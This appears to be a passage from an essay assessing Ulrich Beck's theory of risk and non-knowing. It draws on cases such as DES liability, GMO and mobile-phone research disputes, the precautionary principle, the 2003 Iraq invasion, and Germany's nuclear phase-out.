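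Standards of causation can have the same effect. Beck describes a lead crystal factory in Bavaria's Upper Palatinate that showered a town with lead and arsenic. Nobody disputed the emissions, but three other glassworks nearby gave off the same pollutants, so nobody could trace a particular injury to one factory. The judge offered to drop the case for a fine of 10,000 marks. Under such a rule, each polluter is safer from liability when there are more of them. Beck calls this "organized irresponsibility", in which each institution follows its own rules and nobody answers for the result. Mythen and Walklate explain the term slightly differently, as the habit of continuing with countermeasures that cannot reduce the danger.

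But courts can change such rules. Doctors used to prescribe the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed cancer fifteen to twenty years later. By then most of the daughters could not prove which company had made the pills. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed them to sue the main manufacturers anyway, with each liable in proportion to its share of the market. This supports Beck's claim that the rules decide who pays, but it also means organized irresponsibility is less fixed in modern law than he suggests.

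### How scientists treat a surprise

Much also depends on which scientists a regulator listens to. *Scientific Cultures of Non-Knowledge in the Controversy over Genetically Modified Organisms (GMO)* (Böschen, Kastenhofer and colleagues, 2006) compares molecular biologists with ecologists, drawing on 36 interviews in Germany, fifteen of them with active scientists.

The molecular biologists wanted as much control over their experiments as possible. One explained that results usually become impossible to interpret when too many variables are uncontrolled. When plants died or grew deformed, researchers seldom had time to find out why, because they were supposed to be producing something, such as a vaccine in a plant. One recalled a project that made a major discovery by investigating why its herbicide-resistant plants had died. The molecular biologists regarded the remaining gaps in their knowledge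 as specific and temporary. Their daily work had shown them how hard it is to change organisms genetically, so they doubted that a modified plant would easily transform others.

The ecologists studying which wild plants might cross with oilseed rape wanted to be surprised. They searched everywhere, even in places that seemed unpromising, and found many such plants in a city district. But as one ecologist admitted, nobody can observe everything, so even researchers looking for surprises have to choose where to look.

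The contrast is believable, and it shows how a well-controlled laboratory can produce both reliable knowledge and blind spots. Böschen and colleagues point out that the length of observation matters too. They use the example of DES, where no trial lasting a few months could have revealed a cancer that took fifteen years to appear. But a handful of scientists describing their own habits can't show how common those habits are or which discipline is more often right. Böschen and colleagues call both approaches equally scientific and rational. That may be fair to the methods, but a given crop either spreads its genes or doesn't, and one method may be better at finding out which.

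*Scientific Nonknowledge and Its Political Dynamics* (Böschen, Kastenhofer and colleagues, 2010) adds mobile phones as a second field and physicians who reason from individual cases as a further group. It also analyses the arguments in 67 interviews with people from government, industry, campaign groups and public research. In each field, more than half of the arguments referred to non-knowledge in some way.

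Each side tended to pick experts whose view of the unknown suited it. The biotechnology industry mostly cited molecular biologists and agricultural scientists. Greenpeace cited ecologists, but it also recruited biologists who stressed how complicated gene regulation is, so the split wasn't strictly by discipline. In 2004 Germany met a Green Party demand by putting its nature conservation agency, whose expertise is mainly in ecology, in charge of assessing the environmental risks of modified crops. The parties had fought over which agency should do the assessment because they expected the choice to affect the result. This dispute is the best evidence in either study for Beck's relations of definition.

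The dispute over phones began with the Swedish oncologist Lennart Hardell, whose group reported that one kind of brain tumour was more common among long-term users. Critics objected that a weak correlation does not establish a cause when nobody knows of a mechanism. They also reasonably distrusted Hardell's use of subgroups, such as people who held the phone on the side where the tumour appeared. If researchers compare twenty independent subgroups and there is no real effect, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one comparison will pass the usual 5 per cent test. Patients who know where their tumour is may also misremember which ear they used.

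Böschen and colleagues treat this as a clash of scientific cultures, and write that the rival views appeared equally valid, though only within each culture. That judgment no longer holds up well, since a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Different research habits may well explain why the scientists disagreed, but later evidence largely settled the question, as it did for tobacco, where it showed harm.

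Officials had to act before that evidence was available, and they disagreed about what should count as evidence. When critics in Sweden brought up individual cases of illness, an official of the radiation protection authority replied that "anecdotal evidence is something else. I don't know how to deal with that." A British expert group said such evidence should count.

A critic of phones can still say that the harm may take longer to appear. No finding can rule this out, which is the flaw in the argument. Böschen and colleagues concede that people can appeal to unknown unknowns merely to obstruct a new technology, though they value the appeal as a reminder of what research leaves out. But the appeal applies to every new product and often to the product it would replace. It favours one over the other only if there is a further reason to expect surprises, such as evidence that a substance stays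 in the environment for decades.

### Whether non-knowing should replace risk

Beck called concepts such as class and nation "zombie categories", meaning that sociologists go on using them after the world they described has gone. Gross (2016), in *Risk as zombie category*, applies the phrase to Beck's own concept of risk, arguing that it no longer fits the world Beck describes and that a theory of not knowing should have complemented or even replaced it. Gross adds that non-knowledge is itself a classical concept, which Georg Simmel brought into sociology long before Beck used it.

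Wehling objects more specifically that calling something a risk assumes people already know roughly what might go wrong and can trace it to a decision. The word also directs attention to the future, although some damage has already happened unnoticed. Wehling recognizes that Beck saw many of these limits, but thinks Beck makes risk and non-knowing look interchangeable by using both vocabularies.

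The point about unnoticed damage is the hardest for Beck to answer because he has no settled term for it, just as he has none for the case of the smokers whom nobody warned. "Non-knowing" at least lets him describe the decades when CFCs collected in the atmosphere and nobody suspected any harm.

But the concept of non-knowing can't also explain what "risk" explains. What people don't know is unlimited, and almost none of it worries them. The ban on liquids in aircraft cabins and the banks' retreat from the Bulgarian reactor both began when somebody imagined a particular disaster. To explain why one gap in knowledge causes an uproar and most don't, we need a concept of anticipated harm, which is what Beck means by risk. Gross is right that Beck needed a theory of non-knowing, but wrong if he thinks it could have replaced the concept of risk.

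It is unclear how much any of this matters to ordinary people. Mythen and Walklate note that researchers have studied how organizations decide under uncertainty extensively, but have done very little work on what individuals think and do when they don't know. They mention private health checks, pollution masks and pepper spray as possible signs of precaution in daily life, but leave open how common these habits are. Wehling cites health researchers who find that people spend much less time on their calculated risks than theorists suppose.

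In Beck's defence, his theory is mainly about institutions, and a regulator has to deal with a gap in the evidence whether or not anyone worries about it. That defence doesn't cover denial, apathy and transformation, the three reactions on which he rests his political hopes, because those are things people do. Mythen and Walklate would like to see comparisons between countries. It would also help to ask people who live beside a phone mast, or who have just started a new medicine, what they think nobody knows about it.

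## The dilemmas of acting before the evidence is in

In the London lecture, Beck contrasts two rules for a product whose effects nobody knows. Under laissez-faire, the product counts as safe until somebody proves it dangerous, whereas under precaution nothing counts as safe until somebody proves it harmless.

If there is no evidence at all about a new food additive, it can be sold under the first rule but not under the second, so the decision depends entirely on the rule. Waiting for more research doesn't avoid the choice, because people either eat the additive or go without it in the meantime.

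The second rule is much harder to satisfy than the first is to break, because one well-documented poisoning can prove danger, but no amount of testing can prove harmlessness. A clean record rules out only the higher rates of harm, as with a reactor's accident-free years. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none suffers a certain side effect, the true rate could still be close to one in a thousand, which would mean nearly 10,000 victims among ten million users. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 patients with no cases.

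Taken literally, precaution would keep every new drug off the market for ever, but no country goes that far. Medicines agencies make companies test a drug first, approve it if the benefits seem to outweigh the harms, and keep watching for side effects. Beck's two rules are extremes, and most real disputes are about how much evidence is enough and who has to produce it.

### Just a small amount

Beck says that trial and error breaks down in many areas, so the dilemma can't always be avoided by trying a technology on a small scale and stopping if it goes wrong. He thinks it impossible to permit "just a small amount" of nuclear energy, genetically modified food or therapeutic cloning.

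Cloning is a poor example. In therapeutic cloning, researchers create an embryo for its stem cells and never implant it. Britain licensed a single laboratory to attempt this in 2004, under a law that forbids keeping an embryo alive for more than fourteen days. Anyone who thinks it wrong to destroy embryos will object to the first one, but that objection is moral, and no experiment could settle it.

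Under European law, food needs no label for genetically modified material that got in by accident and makes up no more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. Keeping the amount that small is difficult. In 1998 American regulators approved a maize called StarLink for animal feed only, because it contained a protein that might cause allergies. Two years later campaigners found it in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. The maize was largely removed from the food supply, and by 2008 so little was left that regulators stopped recommending tests for it. A gene that had spread into wild plants would be much harder to remove.

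Nuclear energy is the best of Beck's examples. A country can build a single reactor, but a mistake in even one large reactor can have enormous consequences. Chernobyl exploded during a safety test, when operators were checking whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running. Wehling, in the Leopoldina volume, says of Fukushima that engineers could learn from such a surprise, but only by accepting too much harm.

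Whether trial and error works therefore depends on how large and how lasting the errors are. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, turned this into a test in 1980. According to Wehling, the test says a decision made in ignorance is rational only if people can quickly discover and easily correct a mistake, and they must actively look for signs of one. Wehling finds this useful but thinks Collingridge underestimated how hard it is to spot an error when nobody knows when, where or in what form the harm will appear. In the case of DES, doctors connected the daughters' cancers with the hormone only by a lucky accident. The European Union requires ten years of monitoring for modified crops, but the monitors still have to guess what to look for.

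Beck expected more technologies of this kind. In the same part of the lecture, he says that people were beginning to combine genetic modification, communications technology and artificial intelligence, and that these technologies undermine the state's monopoly on the use of force. He feared an "individualization of war" unless governments soon took effective global measures. He doesn't explain how this would happen. A similar list in the introduction to *World at Risk* names human genetics, reproductive medicine and nanotechnology, but not AI.

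### Descartes's demon

Beck turns to Ewald, whose history of insurance he also uses, to discuss decisions that nobody can safely test. Ewald distinguishes prevention, in which experts deal with a harm that science can measure, such as measles, from precaution, which deals with uncertainty in the science itself. According to Aradau and van Munster's *Governing terrorism through risk* (2007), Ewald reserves precaution for cases where the possible damage is also serious and irreversible.

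Ewald models precaution on the doubt in Descartes's *Meditations*. Descartes imagined that a malicious demon was deceiving him about everything, to see whether any belief would survive. Ewald asks people to doubt in the same way before they act. They must consider what they don't know, what they dread and what they suspect, and "imagine the worst possible", as if the demon had hidden something terrible in an apparently innocent enterprise.

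Beck concludes that experience and science are no longer enough for decision-makers. They have to consider every scenario, however improbable, and so must add "imagination, suspicion, fiction, fear" to what they know. He is uneasy about this and says that the boundary between rationality and hysteria becomes blurred.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 put a failure of imagination first among the American government's failings. Imagining a disaster is a reason to investigate it, but it doesn't show that anyone should pay to prevent it. In his 2009 article, Beck describes the calculation behind precaution as "spend a cent today, save a Euro tomorrow", assuming that the threat really exists. If it may not exist, the cent is well spent only when the chance of losing the euro is above one in a hundred, and the demon can't supply that probability.

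Descartes did not apply the test of the demon to practical life. He wrote that he could safely doubt everything because he was seeking knowledge and did not have to act. He recommended acting on probable opinions, just as a traveller lost in a forest does best to keep walking in one direction. Ewald, by contrast, uses the demon test to decide what people may do, even though almost every belief fails it.

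The legal versions of the precautionary principle are more modest. Aradau and van Munster trace the principle to German environmental policy of the early 1970s. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 requires some indication of possible danger before anyone invokes the principle, so an imagined danger is not enough.

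### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq is Beck's hardest example. He says in the London lecture that the United States and its allies fought the war at least partly to prevent terrorists from getting chemical or nuclear weapons, although "we cannot know" whether they would have done so. He adds that doing nothing would have been "equally based on not-knowing". Terrorists might have acquired the weapons precisely because governments decided that they could not know and left Iraq alone.

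Tony Blair, the British prime minister, defended the war in much the same way in March 2004. In a speech that Aradau and van Munster quote, he said that intelligence is not hard fact and asked critics, "Would you prefer us to act, even if it turns out to be wrong?"

It had turned out to be wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons in 2003. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam Hussein hoped to resume work on weapons once sanctions ended. Over the following years American troops found several thousand old chemical shells and warheads, all from before 1991.

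A fair judgment of the decision to invade depends on what governments knew in March 2003 and what they could still have found out. The empty arsenals do not by themselves show that the decision was bad. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and had found no stockpiles. On 7 March their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The inspections already under way could therefore have closed at least part of the gap in knowledge.

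War also risked helping terrorists obtain chemical or biological agents, which it was supposed to prevent. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had warned in February 2003 that this would be more likely if the Iraqi regime collapsed. Islamic State, which grew out of the insurgency that followed the invasion, later made its own mustard gas and used it in 2015.

Beck is right that both choices rested on non-knowing, but this doesn't make them equally reasonable. By Collingridge's test, continuing the inspections was clearly better, since governments could still have invaded in the autumn. The invasion couldn't be reversed, and it led to well over 100,000 violent deaths. The best counterargument is that Iraq let the inspectors in only because an army stood at its border, and the army could not stay there indefinitely. Governments could have weighed this drawback of waiting without imagining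 the worst.

### Why politicians overreact

Beck thinks that politicians are under pressure to choose the drastic option. Failing to act hurts them much more than overreacting, so they promise security even though, as he writes in the Seoul article, such guarantees are impossible. After an attack there are victims, and investigators ask which minister ignored which warning. If the government acts and no attack comes, nobody can tell whether the measures worked or there was never a threat. This makes a precaution such as the airline liquids rule hard to repeal.

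But overreaction sometimes hurts the officials responsible for it. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused a paralysing nerve disease in roughly one recipient in 100,000, the government stopped the programme, and the head of the responsible agency lost his job. The Iraq War also badly damaged Blair. Both precautions had victims the public could see. Beck's rule fits better when a precaution burdens each person only slightly, as a longer airport queue does, or when the burden falls on people with few supporters.

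In 2001 Britain allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them. Aradau and van Munster write that the state no longer had to show guilt, and the prisoners had to prove that they were harmless. They cite a newspaper report that the evidence could be as slight as a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels.

Detaining people who can't show that they will never help a terrorist extends Beck's second rule of proof from products to people. Nobody could ever show that, and those who fail lose their freedom, whereas a company that can't show that a solvent is harmless loses only a product. The case for shifting the burden of proof in chemicals law therefore doesn't apply to criminal justice.

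Beck warns in the London lecture that states may end up abolishing the open society without averting the terrorist threat, and that most people seem to put security before freedom. In *World at Risk* he even writes of authoritarian "failed states" in the West. Britain's response was less extreme. Its highest court ruled in December 2004 that the detentions violated human rights, and Parliament replaced them with control orders, which could impose curfews and electronic tags. The suspects regained some liberty but still lived under restrictions without having been convicted of anything.

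### Chemicals and terrorists

Aradau and van Munster, who work on international security, doubt that Beck's concept of risk suits the war on terror. He developed it during environmental conflicts in Germany, and it describes dangers that nobody can know or measure. Yet governments fighting terrorism profiled travellers, gathered intelligence and watched whole populations, in what Aradau and van Munster call "an insatiable quest for knowledge". When an official report found nothing exceptional about the four men who bombed London in July 2005, one lesson was that anybody might be a terrorist and the state should therefore watch everybody.

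Beck thinks such failures show that the state only pretends to be in control. Aradau and van Munster think the failures sustain the system, because each one becomes a reason for new techniques. Following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, they treat risk as a way of governing people and ask how officials use it.

Beck and Aradau and van Munster disagree less about surveillance than it seems. Beck says in the lecture that the state had to renew and expand its claims to knowledge and control just when it discovered how little it knew. The environmental origin of his concept also matters little, since Aradau and van Munster base their own account on precaution, which they acknowledge has the same origin.

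They have a stronger point about democracy. Beck hoped that disputes over risk would open closed decisions to public debate, but precaution against terrorism favours speed and decisions by officials. One reason is that terrorists act intentionally, so publishing everything known about a plot helps the plotters, whereas publishing everything known about a solvent helps the people it might harm. Governments can therefore defend secrecy about terrorism far more easily than secrecy about pollution. Beck distinguishes terrorism from side effects by intention, but he doesn't consider how this difference affects who can take part in the decision.

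### A rule that forbids everything

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. A regulator who blocks a drug until somebody proves it harmless leaves patients with the disease. Nobody has proved that blocking the drug is harmless either, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein says people think the principle guides them because they notice only some of the risks.

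The objection defeats Beck's second rule as worded, but not the Rio version, which forbids nothing. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. It may then make sense to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This helps only if some worst outcomes are worse than others, and they can all be equally bad if we count every catastrophe we can imagine.

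Beck shares Sunstein's premise that every option can carry risks. In the introduction to *World at Risk*, he writes that many big decisions are choices between different risks, which are often hard to compare. He complains that advocates play down the uncertainties of the option they prefer, and gives the example of the plan to fight climate change with new nuclear power stations.

Germany made the opposite choice after Fukushima and closed its last reactors in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. An international group of experts estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. If both estimates are roughly right, the closures killed about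 as many people every four years. This comparison leaves out the towns that people had to abandon, and Germany could have closed its coal plants first. Even so, Beck goes too far when he calls such risks barely comparable, because people can at least compare the deaths, even if they disagree about how to weigh them against an evacuated region.

### Voting on what nobody knows

Wehling accepts that no general rule will solve the problem, but thinks people can still make well-founded decisions about things they don't know. He discusses a proposal by the environmental chemist Martin Scheringer and colleagues to judge chemicals by how long they last and how far they travel. Under this test, industry should not release a substance that lasts a long time and travels far, even if nobody has any idea what harm it might do. CFCs would have failed the test in 1930. In 2023 five European countries used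 similar reasoning when they proposed restricting thousands of PFAS, the so-called forever chemicals, as a group. The test misses other dangers, such as thalidomide, which leaves the body within days but does permanent damage to an unborn child.

Another proposal is to run projects openly as experiments. If an old factory's records are gone, nobody may know what is buried under it, but workers can start cleaning up, see what they find and change the plan. After each surprise, the people involved decide again whether to go on. This makes sense when the surprises stay on the site. Wehling points out that nobody can guarantee that for nuclear power, genetically modified crops or climate engineering. He wants a public debate before any of those begin, with never starting as a real option.

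Governments tend to leave the assessment of risks to experts, but scientists have no final authority on how much remains unknown. Wehling thinks this leaves more room for democracy. He would therefore begin by treating the competing views of the unknown as equally legitimate, and then have people argue each case. That is a good way to start a debate, though by the end some views should prove better supported than others.

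Aradau and van Munster's account suggests a less hopeful outcome, in which leaders use the same lack of evidence to decide as they please. Iraq offers some support for both views. The House of Commons voted for war by 412 to 149 on 18 March 2003, so Britain did make a democratic choice. But Blair had told the public six months earlier that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. An official review found in 2004 that the government's published dossier had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. With those warnings, Members of Parliament might still have voted for war, but they would have known how uncertain the evidence was.
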